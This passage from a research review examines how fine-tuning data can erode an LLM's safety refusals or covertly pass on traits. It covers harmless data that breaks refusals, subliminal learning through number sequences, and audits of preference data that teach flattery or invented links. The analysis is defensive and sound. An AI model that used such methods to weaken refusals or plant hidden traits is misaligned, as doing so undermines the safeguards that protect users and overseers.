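| The whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The top-ranked Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which led to 65.8%. A low score may not mean that examples are safe. The lowest-ranked Dolly examples did more damage than random ones, although the results varied a lot between runs.

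Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or math problems. Even randomly chosen examples of these types had an effect: 100 lists from Alpaca led to 39.4% compliance and 100 math examples to 56.3%. When He and colleagues reformatted the 100 random answers as lists, compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, so format alone can have a large effect. They suggest that safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins, and that lists teach the model to open differently. Someone checking the data for harmful content would miss this, but lists and math problems are easy to count.

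He and colleagues tested whether removing the risky examples also removes the benefit of training, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training on 100 random problems led to 41.0% compliance with harmful requests, and training on the 100 ranked lowest by gradients led to 19.4%. Math accuracy rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the random problems and to 19.2% with the low-ranked ones. They describe the resulting math skills as similar, but with gains this small and only 500 test questions, it is hard to tell whether the safer subset kept the benefit. The activation ranking failed on GSM8K, where its top 100 problems led to less compliance (18.3%) than its bottom 100 (47.3%).

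### Retests on newer models

The examples that Llama 2 7B ranked highest also did more damage than random ones in three other models, including Llama 3 8B (57.0% for the activation ranking, against 25.9% for random examples). The effect has not carried over well to some later models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues ranked highest. Its average harm rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. For Qwen3 4B, the ratings were 1.04 and 1.00. Wang and colleagues found a larger effect from harmless prompts that the starting model tends to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers, so it may be worth checking a dataset for such prompts.

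In speech models, how closely harmless data resembles harmful content still strongly affects how much it weakens refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio chosen for this resemblance raised compliance with harmful requests from under 10% to as much as 87.12%.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether a developer could preserve a model's refusals by training only on low-ranked examples. They re-ranked Alpaca using Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. It complied with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples and 52.7% after training on the 100 lowest-ranked. Using the ranking helped, but the model still complied with far more harmful requests than before fine-tuning. The test may slightly understate how well the method works, because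 Guo and colleagues describe comparing examples only with harmful answers, without the subtraction that He and colleagues had found essential.

The training method mattered far more than the choice of examples. In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, training on 100 Alpaca examples brought compliance to 75.4% with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and to 2.4% with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, compliance was 71.2% with full fine-tuning and 44.8% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning on only 100 examples also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, while with LoRA it stayed at 68.2%. Some of the collapse in refusals may therefore be due to general damage from their full fine-tuning recipe.

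### Measuring properties of a whole dataset

If simple properties of a dataset predicted the loss of refusals, a developer wouldn't need gradients at all. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for such properties. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on six datasets: Alpaca, three specialist collections (engineering, law and cybersecurity) and two collections of openly harmful answers. They then used three automated attacks, which alter a harmful request until the model complies, and compared the success rates with 13 properties of the data. Six were significantly correlated with success:

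| Property | Rank correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| Length of answers | 0.71 |
| Toxicity of prompts | 0.71 |
| Toxicity of answers | 0.70 |
| Variety of words in prompts | 0.61 |
| Positive sentiment of prompts | -0.66 |
| Variety of words in answers | -0.71 |

These correlations rest on only six datasets, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. The reported p-values, such as 0.0009 for a correlation of 0.71, match a calculation with 18 data points, which would count each of the three attacks on each model separately. But attacks on the same model are not independent evidence about its training data. With six data points, the p-value for the same correlation would be above 0.1, even before correcting for the 13 properties tested.

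The two harmful datasets also account for nearly all of the effect. They raised the average attack success rate from 18.8% to 42.5% and 61.7%, whereas the four ordinary datasets raised it to between 20.0% and 21.7%. Pandey and colleagues used 80 harmful requests, so the ordinary datasets changed the outcome for about one to two requests per attack. When they made 400 harmful requests directly, without an attack, the ordinary datasets increased compliance by at most 0.75 percentage points. Among the ordinary datasets, a lower toxicity score didn't always mean a smaller effect. Answers in the legal collection were less toxic on average than those in Alpaca, but the legal collection raised attack success slightly more.

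The study shows that toxic training data weakens refusals, as a developer would expect, but it provides little evidence that length or vocabulary can distinguish a risky ordinary dataset from a safe one. Pandey and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their measures can screen new data.

### How curvature could mislead a first-order screen

The gradient score from He and colleagues estimates the effect of the first training step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a dataset can look safe at that step and still damage refusals later.

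They begin by assuming that the starting model is already as good as it can be at some skill, in this case refusing harmful requests. Any small change $\Delta$ in the weights can then only make it worse, by about

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the probabilities of the model's answers to those requests change as the weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that a few directions account for nearly all of this sensitivity, so a weight change does little damage to refusals unless it moves along those directions.

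This should make fine-tuning safe. If 1,000 of a model's 3 billion directions were sensitive, a random change would have only about one three-millionth of its squared length along them. But gradient descent doesn't move in random directions, and its direction changes during training. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

$$\Delta(t) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g,$$

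where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and $H$ is the Hessian of that loss. The first term is the initial direction. The second describes how the path bends. Even if $g$ is at right angles to every sensitive direction, $Hg$ may not be.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, and only $y$ affects refusals. If the fine-tuning loss is $x + xy$, its gradient at the start is $(1, 0)$, so the first step changes only $x$, and a first-order score would give this dataset a risk of zero. But once $x$ is negative, increasing $y$ also lowers the loss. Between training times $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.2$, $y$ grows fourfold, from about 0.005 to 0.02. If the sensitivity to $y$ is 100, so that the damage to refusals is $50y^2$, the damage grows sixteenfold, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

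Springer and colleagues generalize this into a law that damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The law requires the sensitivity to be concentrated in a few directions, the initial gradient to be nearly perpendicular to those directions, and the bending term to have at least a minimum component along them, a condition they call curvature coupling. The researchers describe the loss of alignment as inevitable when these conditions hold.

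The proof has a gap because its approximate formula for damage omits terms of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ can be larger than the $t^4$ term in the law. At $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$. The proof therefore also has to show that the omitted terms vanish or don't cancel the damage. The weaker claim, that a path can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and bend into them, doesn't need this step, as the example with two weights shows.

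### What the experiments support

There is reasonable evidence that sensitivity is concentrated. Springer and colleagues found a few dominant directions in every part of the two models they examined. Guo and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.1 8B, where the steepest direction accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions.

Neither group measured curvature coupling, so it is unknown how often real datasets meet that condition. Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score, which puts the change in weights after fine-tuning into the formula for damage. The score can therefore only be computed after training, although they present it as a way to assess risk beforehand. With full fine-tuning, it separated harmful data and bad medical or financial advice from ordinary data. It did not single out He and colleagues' top 100 examples from Alpaca, the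 harmless-looking set for which a warning would have been most useful, and it did not work reliably with LoRA.

Their harm ratings, again on a scale from 1 to 5, also make the loss look less than inevitable:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
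| 100 random GSM8K problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| Top 100 from Alpaca | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on summaries or math problems did not make Llama more harmful, but the same math problems made Qwen far more harmful. With LoRA, they made Qwen more harmful than the examples He and colleagues had selected as risky did.

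Guo and colleagues' measurements raise a further difficulty. Extra safety training made Llama's refusals *less* sensitive to changes in the weights, by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. According to the formula, the same movement should then do about a hundredth of the damage. But 100 harmless examples still raised that model's compliance from 0% to 59.6%. Sensitivity at the starting weights thus seems to be a poor guide to how easily refusals will break. (The low sensitivity may partly reflect how confidently the model refuses, since an answer that is already almost certain produces only small gradients.)

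### Screening despite curvature

Because of curvature, a low first-order score doesn't prove that a dataset is safe. If a model already refuses as well as it can, the gradient of its loss on refusals is zero, and a score based on that gradient alone would be zero for every dataset. The score from He et al. avoids this problem because it also uses harmful answers, which have large gradients because a safe model assigns them low probability. It still describes only the first step of training, but it was good enough to find examples that did several times as much damage as random ones in Llama 2, so a first-order score can still be informative despite curvature.

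A developer could also estimate the bending. Springer and colleagues think the full second-order calculation takes too much computation, but the formula needs only the product $Hg$, not the whole Hessian. The developer could approximate $Hg$ by taking one tiny step along the gradient and computing the gradient again, because the difference between the two gradients is roughly proportional to $Hg$. The developer would still need to know the sensitive directions. An estimate at the starting weights would also become less accurate as training went on, though repeating the measurement during a short trial run would help.

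Changing the training method can also help preserve refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that constrains how fine-tuning changes the model's internal geometry. When the training data was GSM8K, it preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA, and math performance remained competitive. In a test with harmful training data, however, a Qwen model scored 63.5% on GSM8K with this method, compared with 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

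Restoring refusals may be even easier than weakening them. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. This may be because signs of a refusal were still present in the activations of the model's middle layers, even though the final layers no longer used them. The repair lowered one model's score on a reading test by 10.6 points. Mixing safety examples into the data from the start worked less well for Qi and colleagues. They added up to 1,000 of them to Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of answer to about a fifth of the requests.

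## Simulating the training by injecting the data's average activation

Unlike lists and math problems, which a reader can count even without suspecting harm, the cause of subliminal learning isn't visible in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first described it in 2025, told a model, called the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, called the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal far more often than before.

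The trait usually passes only between copies of the same model. Anthropic reports an exception, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were probably trained from the same checkpoint. So the numbers seem to carry quirks of a particular model rather than general associations, such as cats having nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should drown out learned associations, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

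A looser variant of subliminal learning does transfer between model families. In *Subliminal learning across models*, Gemma 3 12B answered everyday requests under instructions to convey love for New York, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or another target. Keyword filters and an LLM judge given the target removed every answer they flagged. Students from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. Those answers do contain faint hints, since the New York set repeatedly recommends public transit as a remedy for climate change. Some students also missed the target slightly, preferring Lenin to Stalin when Stalin was the target.

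### Adding the average to the model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast such effects without training. They first ran the untrained model over the dataset and recorded the activation at the last token of each example, at every layer. For layer $l$ and $n$ examples, the average is

$$m^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}.$$

They then put test questions to the same untrained model, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and changed its activations as it answered:

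$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, m^{(l)}.$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the model's ordinary activation and $\alpha$ is a multiplier. The share of answers that mention pandas is the forecast of how often the trained model will mention them.

Unlike a trait direction, this average requires no contrasting answers, but a researcher still has to think of asking the model about pandas. The average includes everything the examples have in common. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing "this is a list of numbers" and the second representing pandas. If neutral number lists average (10, 0) and the panda teacher's lists average (10, 0.5), adding twice the panda teacher's average shifts the activation by (20, 1). Most of that shift is unrelated to pandas, and a larger multiplier makes the model incoherent before the panda part gets very strong. Subtracting the neutral average first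 would leave (0, 0.5), which a researcher could amplify much further.

For pandas, Wang and colleagues used number sequences, and for the other three targets they used the filtered answers written by Gemma. The results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that mentioned the target, were:

| Target | Untrained | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
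| Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

### How reliable the forecasts were

The table gives little support for Wang and colleagues' claim that the method predicts reliably. The panda and UK forecasts are close, but the real changes ranged from a fall of 72.4 points to a rise of 89.0, while the forecast changes all lay between 7.2 and 12.6. Measured on the changes, $R^2$ is about 0.07, so the method did barely better than predicting the average change every time. It ranked the four targets correctly, but only narrowly, since the forecasts for Reagan and panda differ by 0.2 points and those for the UK and New York by 0.4. Besides the Reagan effect, it also underestimated a large panda effect in Qwen2.5-32B, where the panda rate reached 63.4% after training, against a forecast of 23.2%.

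The New York forecast has the wrong sign, and the way Wang and colleagues chose the multiplier made that almost inevitable. They tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that produced the most bias while the model still wrote coherently. A multiplier of 0 gives the untrained rate, so a search for the most bias can predict a rise or no change, but never a fall.

Fine-tuning on neutral data, the control, also cut mentions of New York, to 0.8%. The rate was 2.6 points higher after training on the pro-New York data, so the forecast arguably got the direction of the hidden signal right. A developer would still want to know that either dataset would nearly eliminate a preference the model started with. Mentions may have dropped because Wang and colleagues also counted those in the reasoning Qwen writes before it answers, and training on very short answers may have shortened that reasoning.

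When a rate moved by less than a threshold, which varied by model and task, they recorded the untrained rate for fine-tuning and a forecast of zero for injection. All four forecasts for neutral data appear as zero, meaning "no change detected" rather than "0% of answers", so readers can't tell how much of Reagan's 12.6-point rise would have come from injecting any set of short answers. Injecting the panda average and then asking about presidents would be another check that takes little compute.

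They report a fuller set of multipliers for Reagan. Oddly, at a multiplier of 2, the rate was 17.6% whether the average came from four examples or 256. Subtracting the average lowered the rate, as it should if the average points toward Reagan. At a multiplier of 3, the four-example average brought the rate to zero because the model had started to produce nonsense.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get around its refusals. The instruction sets came from He and colleagues' work on harmless examples that weaken refusals and had 100 examples each, while the code sets had 6,000.

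| Training data | Untrained | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some about safety | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions, none about safety | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

All four forecasts have the right sign, but the method only predicts rises and all four rates rose, so this doesn't test whether it can predict direction. It ranked the two instruction sets correctly but overstated both effects. A multiplier of 1 would have given 43.25% and 46.90%, much closer to the actual rates, but for Reagan the predicted effect was far too small even with the best multiplier. No single multiplier would have worked for both the instruction sets and Reagan, and a developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which to use.

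In the first row, subtracting twice the average also raised the unsafe rate, to 48.00%, slightly more than adding it did. If the average were a direction toward unsafe behavior, subtracting it should not raise the rate. For that dataset, injection may simply have disturbed the model enough to make it refuse less often. The result for the second instruction set makes more sense, because subtracting the average left the rate almost unchanged (40.35%).

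The method saves time. On one GPU, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, while LoRA training took 2,519. For Gemma 3 12B, the forecast took 708 seconds and training took 7,371. But training Qwen3-14B still took only 42 minutes, and a developer who can wait that long can measure the side effects directly. The savings would matter more for a dataset that takes days to train on.

Such a dataset would probably also be a mixture, a case Wang and colleagues leave to future work. If 5% of the examples carried the signal, the average would contain a twentieth as much of it. Compensating would take a multiplier 20 times as large, and the model's output becomes incoherent long before that.

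### Why an average might carry the trait

The best evidence for injection comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). They measured the average shift in a model's activations when a system prompt such as "You love cats" replaced a neutral one. When they added this one vector to a model without the prompt, a student trained on the numbers that model generated picked up the preference. Removing the vector from a prompted teacher almost entirely prevented the student from picking it up. Fine-tuning also shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behavior.

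This is a plausible explanation of how training a model on numbers can make it favor cats. Adding the vector makes a model talk about cats and, through accidental connections in its weights, slightly changes which numbers it generates. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves the numbers. A student can match those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. Another model has different accidental connections, so training it on the same numbers doesn't teach it the same vector.

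The account also gives a way to predict transfer before training, from how well the vector steers the untrained model. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, this had a correlation of 0.752 with how strongly the student acquired the preference. For four animals, steering could not bring out the preference, and it did not transfer at all. But Blank and colleagues computed the vector from the teacher's prompt, which a developer who has only the data doesn't know. Injection depends on the separate claim that the vector can also be recovered from the average activation on the data.

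A second theory concerns probabilities. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, assume that the effect of a system prompt $s$ on the log-probability of an answer is roughly an inner product of two vectors:

$$\log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x) \approx \left\langle \psi(x, y),\; \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing) \right\rangle.$$

The vector $\psi$ depends only on the training example, and the difference $\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ depends only on the system prompt, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. When the left side is positive, the example leans toward the behavior that $s$ describes. For answers sampled from a teacher with prompt $s$, the left side averages to a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the teacher's numbers must lean toward its prompt on average, however slightly. Syla and Li (2026) give the remaining step in their notes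 on a lecture about this work. If fine-tuning leaves $\psi$ nearly unchanged and mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$ toward the sum of the examples' vectors, these slight leanings add up to a visible change.

The effect also occurs with ordinary preference data, not just with numbers from a biased teacher. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected the preference pairs that leaned most toward a chosen system prompt. Models trained on those pairs took on the prompted behavior, including answering in a language that the pairs never used.

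Detecting a trait by adding up faint leanings takes a lot of data. Suppose each example leans toward the trait by 0.02, with random variation of 1 in either direction. Over 10,000 examples, the leanings sum to 200 and the random part to about 100, so the trait stands out. Over four examples, the sums are 0.08 and about 2, so the random part hides the trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. The average in the four-example Reagan forecast was therefore probably picking up themes present in most of the answers, or an effect that any similar text would have had, rather than faint leanings.

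Hadley and Gultepe tested whether average activations contain the hidden trait. They took 512 number sequences from a teacher steered toward an animal and 512 from an unbiased model, ran the untrained model on both sets, and subtracted one set's average activation from the other's. The difference did not correlate with the vector used to steer the teacher, and adding it to the model's activations did not change the model's favorite animal. Average gradients did correlate with the vector, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. When the data came from a teacher with a system prompt, as Wang and colleagues' panda data did, neither activations nor gradients showed anything useful.

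This conflicts with the panda forecast. Both results could be correct, since the models differ and Wang and colleagues injected at all layers at once. But Hadley and Gultepe's test is more convincing because their subtraction isolates what is peculiar to the biased data. Wang and colleagues do have evidence of a hidden signal in the New York data, since the untrained model's intermediate layers gave "New York City" a higher probability when the model read that data than when it read neutral data. However, those answers are prose with faint associations. The evidence suggests that activations can reveal hints too weak for a keyword filter, but it gives little indication of whether they can do the same for lists of numbers.

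Hadley and Gultepe also dispute part of the steering account. In their experiments, students of steered teachers learned something close to the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without doing so.

### The same data under different settings

As with emergent misalignment, the result depends on the training settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a preference for eagles passed to Qwen2.5-7B strongly at LoRA rank 64, weakly at rank 8, and not at all under full fine-tuning. The system prompt also mattered. After rank-32 training on data from a teacher model that preferred wolves, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

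*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that the effect appears at every rank and under full fine-tuning, once the learning rate suits the rank and there is enough data, in some cases up to a million examples. Calling the effect an artifact was therefore too strong. In one full fine-tuning run, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly for a thousand steps before "cat" appeared in any sampled answer. A developer who tests by sampling answers could stop training during those steps and conclude that the data was clean.

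### Finding the prompt that fits the data

If a teacher's data leans toward its prompt, a developer can try to recover the prompt from the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, with enough data, the system prompt that produced the teacher's answers makes them more probable than any other system prompt does. Their method, SALVE, first learns a "soft prompt", a sequence of 128 vectors that stands in for a system prompt and makes the data as probable as possible. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

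On number sequences from teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. With that prompt, the untrained model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teacher's real prompt and 5% with the default one. A search in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed the prompts never succeeded. For the cat data, it suggested a "strict numeric puzzle solver", which fairly describes the data's appearance.

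SALVE has two advantages over injection. It doesn't require anyone to guess that the data concerns cats, and it works on mixtures. Hu and colleagues found that it identified the trait whenever the mixed data still changed the student, though it was less reliable when the teacher had been steered instead of prompted. It also identified traits in datasets that had no effect on a student trained in the usual way, so a developer can use it to decide what to test for, but not to predict how large the effect will be.

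### Starting rates and starting activations

New York's collapse under neutral training is an extreme case of a more general effect. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on data from teachers with no animal preference and tracked the probability of various animals during training. Some probabilities still rose, some fell and some spiked briefly. Animals that started out more probable fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 for training on worked math problems and 0.87 for number sequences.

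This is partly because a probability near zero has little room to move. The size of the fluctuations also depended on the data. For every 10 points of starting probability, the standard deviation over training rose by about 0.7 points with math problems and 0.14 with numbers. Even with math problems, a preference that starts at 76% would have a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so ordinary fluctuation can't explain what happened to New York.

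Forecasters can judge a predicted change in a trait by comparing it with the change that neutral data in the same format causes. This comparison takes extra training runs, but a developer can reuse them for many datasets. A predicted rise of three points means little if neutral data can shift the trait by that much.

The untrained model's activations also partly predict which *questions* the model will answer harmfully after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded activations on test prompts before fine-tuning models on bad advice and similar data. They measured how far each activation extended along 150 randomly chosen directions, then fitted a regression to predict the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned model's answers from those measurements. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the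 variation in scores.

That is a respectable result for a method that never looks at the training data, but ignoring the data limits what the method can do. The regression needs scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so a developer could use it to extend a small test to more questions, but not to avoid training. Its input activations are also the same for every dataset. Different datasets produced different patterns of misalignment across the questions, and predicting those differences requires using the data.

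## Auditing a preference dataset for what it will teach

Injecting a dataset's average activation works poorly partly because the average contains everything the examples have in common. Preference data gives a cleaner signal because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so comparing them cancels out the subject and much of the content. The model may learn any difference between chosen and rejected answers that persists across thousands of pairs.

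### What cancels and what remains

One DPO step on a pair moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

If both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence contributes equally to both terms and cancels out. Later words that appear in both answers cancel only partly, because different words come before them. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the result in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the gradient's entries were close to zero under DPO, compared with 4% to 20% under supervised fine-tuning.

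The differences between chosen and rejected answers drive the training, but they may not be the differences the developer intended. A simple way to build preference data is to take every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from a weaker one. Any quirk that distinguishes the two models, such as frequent use of tables, then tends to distinguish chosen from rejected answers throughout the dataset. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that data from a single pair of models carries systematic signals beyond the intended preference, and that these can limit improvement on the intended task.

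### How a reward tilts the model

In theory, preference training ends with the model that earns the highest average reward $r$, minus a penalty for diverging from the original model $\pi_0$. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. There is an exact formula for that model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training "tilts" the original model by multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. Suppose the original model gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a plain one 80%. If the flattering answer's reward is higher by $1.39\beta$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{1.39} \approx 4$, from 1:4 to 1:1, and the trained model flatters half the time. In DPO, the preference pairs imply the reward, and training looks for the tilt that best fits those pairs.

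Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the reward as a combination of many concepts, such as being correct, polite or neatly formatted. If $c_i(x,y)$ scores how strongly an answer shows concept $i$, then

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Each concept adds its own term, so in principle a developer could inspect the terms and remove the unwanted ones before training.

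Treating the terms separately is safe only if the concepts are independent. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering. Of the flattering answers, 80% are long, compared with 20% of the others. The reward has no term for flattery, but it multiplies the odds of long answers by four. After training, 68% of the answers are flattering. If length and flattery had been unrelated, the share would have stayed at 50%.

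The formula also implies that training can't produce an answer the original model never gives, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. When Bhalla and colleagues wanted to teach Llama 3.1 8B new habits, such as working goblins into its explanations, they first added examples to the supervised training data so that preference training had something to amplify. A more serious limit for predicting side effects is that the pairs reveal the reward only on the dataset's own prompts. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how it generalizes, which the formula doesn't predict.

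### From pairs to a ranked list of predictions

Bhalla and colleagues designed an audit that lists what a preference dataset is likely to teach. They tested it on Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning on Dolci's instruction data, and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the model's activations. Then they ran both answers of every pair through the model and recorded the share of tokens on which each feature was active.

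Single features are often too narrow to describe a behavior, so they grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave 814 groups. They also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters according to which feature groups were active in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. Using that information would have made the test circular, because a cluster built from pairs whose chosen answers refuse would inevitably show that chosen answers refuse. In a cluster of pairs about violent stories, both chosen and rejected answers can include refusals, so comparing their frequency is informative.

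To score a pair, each feature counts as 1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, as -1 in the opposite case, and as 0 otherwise. The average over a feature group is the pair's score, $u$. The audit then compares pairs inside a cluster with all the others:

$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}.$$

If a group has ten features, of which four appear only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, the pair scores 0.3. If the scores average 0.25 inside the cluster and 0.05 outside it, $\Delta$ is 0.20. Subtracting the outside average is useful because chosen answers are often longer, and longer answers tend to activate more features whatever they are about. But if a trait is more common in chosen answers by the same margin across the whole dataset, its $\Delta$ is zero in every cluster, so a developer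 should also look at the overall averages.

Finally, Bhalla and colleagues calculated $\Delta$ separately for the odd and even rows of the dataset. They kept the combinations of cluster and feature group for which $\Delta$ had the same sign in both halves and ranked them by the smaller of the two effects. A language model wrote descriptions of the groups and clusters so that a person could read the list.

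The sign check is weak by itself because there are about 417,000 combinations, and half of those with no real effect would pass by chance. Ranking by the smaller effect does more to push flukes down the list. Neither step helps much with near-duplicates, such as a long series of prompts from one user with an unusual hobby, because these end up in both halves of the data.

A second version of the audit starts from the prompts. It groups the features that are active in prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts activate each group most strongly, and tests whether the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs differ in an unusual way. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice, which an overall count of refusals can't do.

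### How the predictions held up

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and measured how much each feature group changed in its answers to Dolci prompts. The first version of the audit predicted these changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The prompt-based version reached 0.58, perhaps because many of its prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

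The 0.9 is weaker evidence about side effects than it looks. The test prompts came from the training dataset, so the result mostly shows that the model learned what the pairs contained and says little about how it behaves on unfamiliar prompts. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so a change that no feature captures would not have shown up as a forecasting error. Bhalla and colleagues describe the figure as a correlation, so it probably reflects how closely the points follow a fitted line, not whether the predicted sizes of the changes were right.

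Safety benchmarks are a better test because their prompts come from outside the dataset. The audit found clusters in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request and the rejected answer refused, which suggested that DPO would weaken refusals. DPO did raise Llama's rate of harmful responses, from 15.7% to 21.7%. But someone who had never seen the dataset might have predicted this, since even harmless fine-tuning data often weakens refusals. The audit also gave no estimate of how much refusals would weaken. Part of the change was welcome, because the share of harmless requests that Llama answered rose from 88.8% to 98.8%.

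The prompt-based audit led to four narrower predictions, which Bhalla and colleagues tested with 100 prompts each. One prediction was that the model would start to flatter people who ask about physics. In one example from Dolci, a user complained about never finding a real explanation of what a photon is. The chosen answer called the concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected answer just gave a definition. After DPO, an LLM judge's rating of the model's praise for physics questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though the test questions contained nonsense equations.

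The other three predictions also came true. The model got better at naming the benchmark a description referred to, wrote cruder fan fiction, and gave far more broken web links when asked for resources on sensitive subjects. Bhalla and colleagues picked these four cases because they were striking, so the results don't show how often predictions from the list come true.

There is little sign that the flattery spread beyond physics. On 15 general sycophancy tests, the model already scored high before DPO, and DPO changed the average only slightly. Most of what the audit found is therefore not a side effect by the strict definition, because the behavior appeared on the kind of prompt the model had learned it from. A developer would still want to know about it, because Dolci is supposed to make a model generally helpful, not teach it to flatter or invent links.

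### Preventing the predicted effects

Once an audit has identified an unwanted effect, the developer can try to train on the dataset without getting it. The simplest way is to filter out the pairs, or the individual tokens, that teach the trait. Bhalla and colleagues also tried three methods that leave the data in place and supply the trait from somewhere else during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts, for example to use plenty of emoji, and the developer drops the instruction afterwards. Steering adds a trait direction to the activations during training. Reward shaping adds a term to the DPO loss:

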